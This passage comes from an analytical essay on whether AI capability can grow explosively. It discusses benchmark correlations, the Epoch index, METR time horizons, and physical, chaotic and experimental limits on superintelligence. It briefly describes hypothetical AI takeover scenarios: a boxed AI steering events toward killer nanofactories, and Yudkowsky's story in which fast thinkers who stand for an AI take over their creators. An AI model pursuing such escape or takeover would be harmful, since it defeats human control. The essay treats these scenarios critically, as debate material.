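Release date may create a correlation between AI models' scores on different tests. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warned that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. A model from 2019 will lose to one from 2025 on almost any test, so including both raises the correlation. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, children with bigger feet tend to know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age.

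Krakauer therefore subtracted from each score the score expected from the model's release date. The average correlation among his five benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, which is also what the formula gives for five tests that correlate at 0.71. Zhu's estimated drop of 15 percentage points is less certain, with a 95% interval from an increase of 5 points to a drop of 33. Kearns made a similar adjustment for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model's network) and concluded that the dominant factor had been largely a stand-in for size.

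These adjustments may remove too much. Newer models are better partly because developers have improved their data and methods, as Zhu points out, so subtracting the trend also subtracts real progress. A proponent of the risk arguments might even welcome Kearns's result, because it would mean that developers can improve a model at nearly everything by making it larger, whether or not what they are increasing should be called "intelligence".

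Scores could also rise together because of training data. Krakauer notes that the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies try to raise their scores on known benchmarks. A bigger and cleaner collection will contain more chemistry, law and programming, so scores in all three could rise even if the model used separate skills for each. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson similarly suggested that people's test scores will correlate without any general ability if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" for what AI benchmarks measure, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than skill with new problems.

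Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in its second principal component, which rises with skill at working through tasks on a computer and falls with skill at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and autonomous AI, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. But the component was only borderline statistically significant.

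The difference matters for an intelligence explosion because in a deep world, an AI that made its successors better programmers would also improve their grasp of physics and of people. In a contingent world, somebody would have to find the data and computing power for each improvement. This is close to Hanson's picture of a mind made of many separate parts. Epoch AI expects broad progress even in a contingent world, for as long as developers can afford it.

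Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. He accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm the change.

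He also finds that after he removes the first component, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. That average mostly follows from the method, because removing the first component from five equally correlated tests always leaves correlations of −1/4. But scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science still rise and fall together, as do those in school arithmetic and programming, which suggests at least two groups of abilities beneath the general trend.

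### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI also gives each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the formula behind it. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. The paper had 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models take every test, but they can be compared through the tests they share with other models, much as two chess players who have never met can be compared through common opponents. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the current number of benchmarks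 at 41. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The formula assumes a single scale, so Epoch AI's ability to calculate an index doesn't show that one exists. Ho and colleagues say that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. The assumption can be tested by checking how well the fitted values reproduce the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values accounted for 81% of the variance on average.

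Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This is weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have been improving different abilities.

### Why raw percentages don't measure unevenness

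A skeptic can point to much larger gaps than these. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Even with tools, it scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many fields, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

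The 40-point gap doesn't show that Astra is much better at mathematics than at everything else, because the tests may differ in difficulty. If two tests both had an α of 1, a hypothetical model with a capability of 2 in every subject would score 88% on the test with a difficulty of 0 and 12% on the test with a difficulty of 4. Real scores can also differ widely within one subject. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini at 78% on a mock version of an American mathematics competition and 19% on an earlier FrontierMath set.

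Tests also have different floors and ceilings. Random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, and errors in an answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Near the top, scores can't distinguish a good model from a much better one, so Astra's 97.6% gives little idea of how far its ability exceeds what the test requires.

A fairer way to look for unevenness is to compare a model's result on each test with the results of other models of the same overall ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a way to do this that keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index but estimates capability from one field's benchmarks alone. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does mathematics as well as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. Both scores are on the same scale, so the 5-point gap measures unevenness in a way that a gap between two raw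 percentages doesn't.

Even so, the index compares models only with other models, and "difficulty" in it means difficulty for AI. If doctoral mathematics is easier for every model than some job a child could do, each can look well balanced beside the others and still have the mixture of brilliance and silly mistakes that *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts. A high index value can't establish dominance over people, because that requires testing people on the same tasks.

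### Kelly's demand for regular doublings

In the 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly asked for evidence that AI "doubles in power on some regular interval" and said he could find none. He wrote that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, and that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. The experts he asked told him they had no metric for intelligence. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly thought this was almost the opposite of an explosion.

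If "smarter than humans" means nothing, as Kelly's first heresy holds, then "twice as smart" means nothing either, and he can't know that it isn't happening. But he was right to ask, because most measures of AI don't provide a quantity that can double. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that someone who gets six out of ten answers right isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. The Epoch index has an arbitrary zero, so a model at 150 isn't twice as capable as a model at 75.

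METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability as a length of time, which is a quantity that can double. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

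In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is less than a third of one doubling. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's horizon that requires 80% success.

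This is far faster than the three years Kelly mentioned. The doublings have been getting quicker, so the interval isn't quite as regular as he asked for, but an irregularity in that direction doesn't support his argument.

It would still be a mistake to say that AI gets twice as smart every few months. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts METR's horizon fairly well, with the formula

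horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The best models' C had been rising roughly linearly, by about 0.55 a year. According to the formula, each year's rise multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. The same progress is therefore linear when measured by C and exponential when measured by the horizon. Kurzweil's levels resemble the linear scale, and METR's horizon provides the doublings Kelly couldn't find. The data don't establish either scale as the true measure of intelligence.

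METR's tasks are mostly about software, so a long horizon doesn't show that a model could run a hospital or win an election. The horizon is also set at a 50% success rate, which is low for work that matters. Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and failing any of them ruins it. If the failures are independent, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete the job about once in a thousand attempts.

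METR also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks can't distinguish a model that can do two days of a person's work from one that can do two weeks of it, so they can't show whether the doublings have continued since then.

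## Limits set by physics, computation and chaos

METR's tasks are too short to show where the doublings end, but some skeptics argue that they must end somewhere. Brooks ends his passage on magic by saying that nothing in the universe is without limit. Kelly argues from the same idea in his fourth heresy, on The Technium. He says that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is presumably finite too. He then asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" and suggests that the limit may otherwise be only a short distance above us.

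Kelly's premise that physical quantities are finite is close enough to the truth. Cosmologists don't know whether space is finite, but no machine could ever use more than a finite part of it. His own examples show that the weak step is inferring that a limit is near because it exists. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 kilometres a second, but the fastest sprinters reach about 12 metres a second, roughly one 25-millionth of that limit.

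Kelly could answer that he is only asking what evidence we have that humans aren't the limit. Some evidence comes from the human brain, which evolved under constraints that no computer shares, because it had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts of power from food. It would be a strange coincidence if the best design under those constraints were also the best design without them. Heninger and Johnson, who argue for low ceilings on some abilities, also find it "a bit suspicious" to assume that people are close to the maximum. Chess programs already play better than any human, and Kelly says that machines exceed us in certain dimensions. His question therefore has to be about the whole mixture of abilities, but his first heresy denies that anyone can rank those mixtures.

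### How much room physics leaves

Physics gives a rough idea of the height of one ceiling. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy it takes to erase a bit. To erase a bit is to set a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1 before. Two different pasts then lead to the same present, and the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

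where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 K, E comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain's 20 watts would therefore pay for at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, erasures a second.

Nobody has measured how much computing a brain does. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) lists published estimates, which differ by a factor of 10³². The last column of the table compares them with Landauer's limit, assuming each operation requires one erasure.

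| What the estimate counts | Operations a second | Room below 7 × 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|
| John von Neumann's estimate of 1958 | 10¹¹ | 70 billion times |
| Synapses multiplied by firing rate | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ | 70,000 to 7 billion times |
| The work of the retina, scaled up to the whole brain | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 7 million to 7 billion times |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 7,000 to 700,000 times |
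| Neurons with some complexity inside each cell | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ | 700 to 700,000 times |
| Proteins and other small structures | About 10²¹ | 7 times |
| The random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ | None |

The bottom row is the amount of computation needed to simulate every molecule in the brain on a digital computer. Simulating a bowl of soup this way would also take a great deal of computation, so the figure doesn't show how much computation thinking requires. If the brain computes with neurons and synapses, physics leaves room for a machine that computes hundreds to billions of times as much on the same power, but there is much less room if the computing happens inside proteins.

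These ratios are loose because an operation isn't the same as an erasure. The estimates count arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. An ordinary chip uses thousands of logic gates for one multiplication, and many gates lose information, as an AND gate does when it takes in two bits and puts out one. A single operation may therefore involve hundreds or thousands of erasures, which would shrink the headroom by the same factor. But Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. Such a machine could beat the figures in the table, but engineers are a long way from building a practical one.

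AI Impacts also lists estimates of 10²² to 10²³ operations a second, based on the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle. These estimates assume that the brain already works at Landauer's limit, so they can't be used to work out how far it is from that limit.

A machine can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as five million brains. Current AI chips do roughly 10¹² simple operations per joule, while Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, so engineers would run into many practical obstacles long before they reached this limit.

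Physics leaves a similar amount of room for faster signals. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster. A nerve signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a machine the size of a small country could exchange messages as quickly as the two sides of a brain. To a mind that thought a million times faster than a person, though, a message to the other side of the world would seem to take more than 18 hours, even at the speed of light.

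So Kelly's suggestion that we may be at the maximum looks wrong for speed and probably wrong for computing power. But having more of either is not the same as achieving more, so a skeptic can give up the suggestion and still argue that some problems would stay hard for any mind, however much hardware it had.

### Chaos and the twelfth bounce

Heninger and Johnson make this argument with chaos theory. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially, so that forecasts soon become useless. They say a superintelligence might have little advantage over us at a task either because people already do it almost perfectly or because it is too hard for anyone. AI Impacts illustrates this with games. A child can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, and nobody can plan far ahead in pinball. Chess is in between, and machines had plenty of room to overtake us at it.

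Suppose that the error in a ball's position grows k times with every bounce. An error that starts at δ has grown to δkⁿ after n bounces. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D, it lasts for

n = ln(D/δ) / ln k

bounces. Let the error grow tenfold each time, start at 10⁻¹⁰ metres (about the width of an atom), and ruin the forecast at 10 centimetres. Then D/δ is a billion, and the forecast lasts nine bounces. An instrument a thousand times more precise raises the number to twelve. The next thousandfold improvement buys only three more.

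AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how far ahead a ball's path can be predicted on a simplified table with three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and separated by gaps of 5 centimetres. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the difference widens as it crosses the gap. The error grows at least fivefold per bounce, so an atom-sized error reaches 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, enough to miss a disk. The essay concludes that no intelligence could predict more than twelve bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from measuring the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom.

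That last claim isn't right. The uncertainty principle is less restrictive for heavy objects, and gravitational-wave detectors track the movements of 40-kilogram mirrors to far less than the width of a proton. For an 80-gram ball, the quantum limit is nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But this correction hardly helps the superintelligence, because ten million times more precision lets it predict only ten more bounces.

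Some stories about AI do depend on impossible forecasts. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI in a box says something that slightly changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, and the consequences unfold as planned until nanofactories are ready to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this plan "ridiculous" because of chaos, but admits that few people's worries depend on such a story.

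Chaotic systems also become unpredictable at very different speeds. The churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but it probably takes more than 100,000 years to become unpredictable, while groups of neurons can become unpredictable in less than a second. And the average behaviour of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its details aren't. For example, we can predict that next July in London will be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain on a given day that month.

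Good pinball players mostly catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back, rather than trying to predict the bounces. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* generalizes the point with a line it attributes to von Neumann: "What we cannot predict, we shall control". A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough holds it upright. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay likewise suggested asking a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

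This is a good answer, but control can replace prediction only for someone who can keep intervening. AI Impacts points out that anyone steering the weather would have to adjust their efforts daily as new errors grew. A machine without access to the system would have to rely on forecasting.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* also objects that if chaos made planning hopeless, it would make human planning hopeless too, and yet people plan. This objection answers a crude version of the argument from chaos, but not Heninger and Johnson, who accept that machines have plenty of room to improve at many tasks. They disagree with the essay about how much of the world's predictable structure people have already found. According to the essay, there is no reason to assume that little is left, and its opponents can't easily show otherwise.

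### The case of the weather

Weather is the standard example of chaos, and a good place to look for undiscovered structure. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days a simulation does worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. They also note that forecasts have improved linearly. They guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while each extra day of forecasting has become exponentially harder, which is what one would expect from the formula for bounces.

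Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the usual limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on past weather, from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared the forecasts with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting data would have reduced the error, made those changes, and repeated the process many times. The average error at ten days fell by 86%. The corrections were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the starting data.

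For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and worked on longer forecasts. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days, by the common standard of a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions. They still had some detectable skill at 33 days.

No forecaster could have done this at the time, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting data. Vonich and Hakim call the result an existence proof, but the altered data may only compensate for GraphCast's faults rather than describe the atmosphere better. When the researchers gave the same data to Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

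In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate the two explanations. They first left the starting data unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so improvement alone doesn't show whether the starting data or the model was at fault. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting data only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, which suggests that much of the earlier gain had come from correcting GraphCast's errors.

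The dispute matters because the two-week limit is stricter than the one in pinball. In the pinball formula k is constant, so someone with good enough instruments could predict as far ahead as they liked. In physics-based simulations of the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by four days, and each further one adds half as much as the last. The total gain would never reach eight days, however good the instruments became. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the limit could be longer than two weeks.

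GraphCast can't settle the question, because AI weather models don't properly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once, and reported that they struggle to reproduce this growth. The clearest failure was in NeuralGCM, where small-scale differences began more than ten times too weak and never caught up. The test covered only one starting date.

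Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think the cause is training data that leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average influence of those motions on large weather systems, but not how those motions amplify errors. The researchers tested this by comparing four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With one-hour steps, small errors grew rapidly, somewhat as they do in physics-based models, but the forecasts remained useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. But in a much simpler artificial system, where the researchers controlled what the training data contained, fuller data also gave more realistic error growth and worse forecasts.

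Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI models have done it with about 40. The estimate was correct for forecasters who search the records for a day almost identical to today, but it looked like a limit on every method, and neural networks work differently. A skeptic who derives a ceiling for superintelligence from the methods people use now could also mistake a limit on some methods for a limit on all of them. Even so, the most favourable of these results concern forecasts weeks ahead, and none would let any mind predict next year's storms.

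### Problems too big to search

Some problems are hard even with perfect information, because there are too many possibilities to check. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses this point to argue against the idea of an all-conquering AI. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Even a computer made from every particle in the universe could not check them all.

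Stockfish beats every human at chess without checking every possible line of play. It discards most lines early and concentrates on the promising ones. Heylighen knows this, and explains that language models likewise avoid a combinatorial explosion by choosing a plausible next word. His argument concerns a machine that must find the best possible plan for a single goal, such as making paper clips. It would need to remove every obstacle, and he concludes that it could never finish, because the things it would have to consider include hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds.

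A paper-clip company can make paper clips without finishing that list. Heylighen's argument counts against perfect optimization, but a dangerous machine would only need a plan good enough to succeed against whatever opposition it met.

Computer scientists have a more exact theory of hardness, though skeptics can easily read too much into it. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits each city once and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. The problem is "NP-hard", which means a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Most researchers believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

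That belief concerns methods that find the exact answer in every case. It is compatible with finding the exact answer in many particular cases, and a good answer in many more. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. For ordinary distances, a simple method from the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the best one. Practical programs usually come much closer, and a delivery firm gains little from eliminating the last fraction of a percent.

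For some problems, an approximate answer is as hard to find as the exact one, and in cryptography an almost correct key is useless. Suppose a machine running on a billion watts tries to guess a 256-bit key, and each guess uses only the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's limit. Trying every key would take about 10⁴⁰ years. Unless the cipher has a flaw that allows a shortcut, no amount of intelligence would make this search practical, so an attacker would look for a way around the encryption instead.

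### Diminishing returns to reasoning

Heylighen's argument about open-ended situations is more persuasive. More computing power helps a great deal with well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code or playing chess. But most important decisions concern societies, markets, ecosystems and other systems whose future is uncertain, and there "additional reasoning ability faces *diminishing returns*" because reliable information runs out and further thought can't replace it. Crime records may show where burglaries are likely, but no system can predict who will commit which crime at what moment, because nobody has the data. He applies the same reasoning to an AI that rewrites its own programs. It might become more efficient, but it wouldn't learn anything new about the world by working on itself, because such learning requires contact with the world and often slow experiments.

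The principle is sound, but it doesn't show where the returns become small. Heylighen includes the weather among his uncertain systems. AI weather models now outperform the best physics-based ones on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Forecasters had been working on the problem for decades, and much of the data was already available. Heylighen cites recent evidence that AI agents still do open-ended research significantly worse than people, but he presents it only as an initial indication.

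Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters more for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term ones, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over the long term. AI Impacts doubts this. A chief executive may also need charm, and if few people have both great charm and great intelligence, the scores would look the same even if intelligence were just as useful in leadership jobs. They might also look the same if voters and company boards were bad at choosing.

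A small advantage can matter a great deal if someone can use it often. A trader who wins 52% of even-money bets has barely better odds on a single bet than a coin toss. After 10,000 independent bets of the same size, the trader can expect to be 400 stakes ahead, and the chance of having lost money is about one in 30,000. Diminishing returns are therefore more reassuring about a single gamble, such as starting a war, than about thousands of small decisions.

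### The threshold for magic

The essay *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* accepts physical limits and argues that people misjudge what those limits allow. It gives five human examples. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky and Jordan from its pavement. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a 19-foot sheet after a 20-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows. Magnus Carlsen played chess blindfolded against ten people. The drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his business from prison, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers by telephone to surrender.

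Readers found weaknesses in most of these examples. Rainbolt's famous clips show his best moments, and he credits practice for his skill. A camera can do much of what Wiltshire did. Blindfold chess is less remarkable than it looks for a strong player, because planning ahead already means picturing positions that aren't on the board. Guzmán had money for bribes, and his brother ran the cartel while he was in prison. Robbers surrounded by police may have good reasons to surrender no matter who is on the phone. One reader pointed out that the feats don't add up to much power, since anyone can own a camera and a chess engine without becoming "god emperor".

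The list is poor evidence that more intelligence brings unlimited power, because most of the people on it are specialists and nobody has shown that they are unusually intelligent in general. One commenter replied that a single person with one extreme skill is nothing new, but a machine with all of those skills at once would be "a completely different game". Another asked for an example of a very clever person with several such skills, and the reply cited language models, which already have at least above-average knowledge of many fields.

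The list is more useful as a warning against setting the limits of intelligence too low. Most people would have said that a photograph of blue sky contains no information about where it was taken. If Rainbolt's guess wasn't just luck, they would have been wrong, perhaps because the light or the camera left some slight trace. Anyone who declares a problem impossible for a better mind has to know how much information the available evidence contains, and people are often bad at judging that.

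## The claim that thinking cannot replace experiments

The two sides of the debate over thinkism also disagree about how much a better mind could learn from the evidence we already have. In his 2008 essay on The Technium, Kelly responds to a line from *Why Work Toward the Singularity*. *Why Work Toward the Singularity* says that even humans could probably solve the problems in question if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly thinks centuries of thinking alone wouldn't be enough, and he calls the idea "a confusion between intelligence and work".

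Kelly says that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every scientific paper in the world, because scientists haven't collected enough of the right data. Collecting it takes months or years of experiments, since nobody can speed up a cell's slow metabolism. Other experiments need equipment, and Kelly says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider.

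The collider is a good example, though Kelly overstates it. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists used the Large Hadron Collider to confirm in 2012 that it exists. Thinking produced the prediction, which was new, but no amount of thinking could have shown that it was true. Kelly's fusion example is weaker. He says that no AI could work out how to build a fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past fission experiments. But physicists have also run fusion experiments for decades, and it's hard to say how much a better mind could learn from those.

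In the 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly argues that computer simulation does not get around this problem, because a simulation runs faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out. He says a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body. At the smallest scale, the numbers support him. An exact quantum description of a group of electrons needs a value for every combination of positions they could occupy. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. If each electron is allowed only ten positions in each of three directions, the description needs 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

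But leaving things out is often harmless. A laptop needs well under a second to calculate where Mars will be in a century, because almost nothing about Mars except its position and velocity affects the answer. We can't use Kelly's rule to determine how much a biologist could leave out of a model cell and still get useful results. He would say that biologists can only find out by comparing the model with real cells, at the speed of real cells, and he is probably right.

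In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations, and that even a machine that had taken in the whole internet would have only a finite amount of data. Few proponents of the risk arguments would disagree. But Pinker doesn't say how much testing each piece of knowledge requires, which is the point in dispute.

### How much faster thinking would help

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law gives a first answer. Suppose that thinking takes a fraction f of the time a project needs, and that a machine does the thinking s times faster. The thinking now takes f/s of the original time, and everything else still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

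1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If half the work is waiting for experiments, even a mind that thinks instantly can only double the pace.

The first Covid vaccines came close to Kelly's ideal case. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna finalized the design of its vaccine two days later. Regulators authorized it on 18 December. If we count only the design as thinking, f was about 0.6%, and a superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 342.

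The formula leaves out that intelligence can also shorten the slow part by organizing it better, as the same example shows. The previous record for developing a vaccine, for mumps, was about four years. Moderna and its rivals beat it by overlapping the stages of their trials and starting to manufacture before they knew that their vaccines worked. These changes saved time even though the human immune system responded no faster.

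So the formula needs another term. If better planning cuts the time spent on experiments by a factor of r, the gain becomes

1 / ((1 − f)/r + f/s)

If f is 0.5 and s is 100, a planner who makes the experiments five times faster speeds up the whole project 9.5 times, whereas the original formula allowed at most a twofold speedup. Kelly's argument assumes that r is close to 1. He accepts that simulations could help scientists pick the most promising paths, and that an AI would ask questions no human would, but he never estimates how many experiments this would save.

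### Getting more from each experiment

It is easy to construct a case where r is enormous. Suppose one gene out of 1,024 controls some trait, switching it off has a visible effect, and each experiment takes a week. Someone who tests one gene at a time could need almost twenty years. Someone who switches off half the genes at once, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, needs ten weeks. A third experimenter could finish in one week by giving each gene a different ten-digit binary number and preparing ten dishes of cells. In the first dish, all the genes whose first digit is 1 are switched off, in the second, all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The dishes that show the effect correspond to the 1s in the responsible gene's number, which identifies the gene.

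Real biology is rarely this simple. Genes interact, and a cell with 512 of them switched off would probably die. Even in this simplified example, the best experimenter has to wait a week for the cells to grow. But that is much less than the twenty years, and the difference is due entirely to thinking.

Machines have already done modest versions of this. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites two examples. A program at Cornell worked out laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums, and a robot called Adam, built by researchers in Aberystwyth and Cambridge, formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them itself. The post argues that if such simple machines can do simple things far better than people, a superintelligence is more likely to manage hard ones. Adam also illustrates Kelly's side, because it could start more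 than a thousand experiments a day, but each one took up to five days while the yeast grew.

Yudkowsky took the argument to an extreme in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that can only be a signal. They stop after a month and a half, having sent about four million bits. The people of Earth have a decade to study the message before the next one arrives. They eventually realize that it contains pictures of a universe with different physics, and that the senders are not very intelligent. They learn the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the aliens' internet, and take over after half a billion years on Earth, which is only three days for the aliens.

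The people in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. The story also contains his claim that an AI watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favoured theory.

He agrees with the objection that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. A single bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, which is why the experimenter with 1,024 genes needed at least ten yes-or-no answers. But he complains that people who hear that a limit exists assume it must be low. He compares this to a supernova, whose power is also limited but far more than a fireproof suit could withstand.

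If half a billion years fit into three days, the thinkers in Yudkowsky's story think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens. That is six million times the advantage in Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation about transistors and neurons. Even so, they can't do everything by thought. After the first picture, they have two leading theories of the alien universe and can't choose between them, although they have years to try. The first 128 bits of the second picture settle the question. Later they get the aliens' physics papers and learn from the aliens' experiments. The thinkers need far less data than ordinary scientists would, but they still need some, and they have to wait for it.

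### What an apple can't tell you

A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the webcam claim in 2023. The physicist grants that the machine could learn a great deal from the first few frames. It could work out that the red patch is a solid object moving through three-dimensional space, and then that it falls with constant acceleration. But the physicist argues that the returns diminish quickly after that, because you could deduce almost everything in the twenty-first frame from the first twenty.

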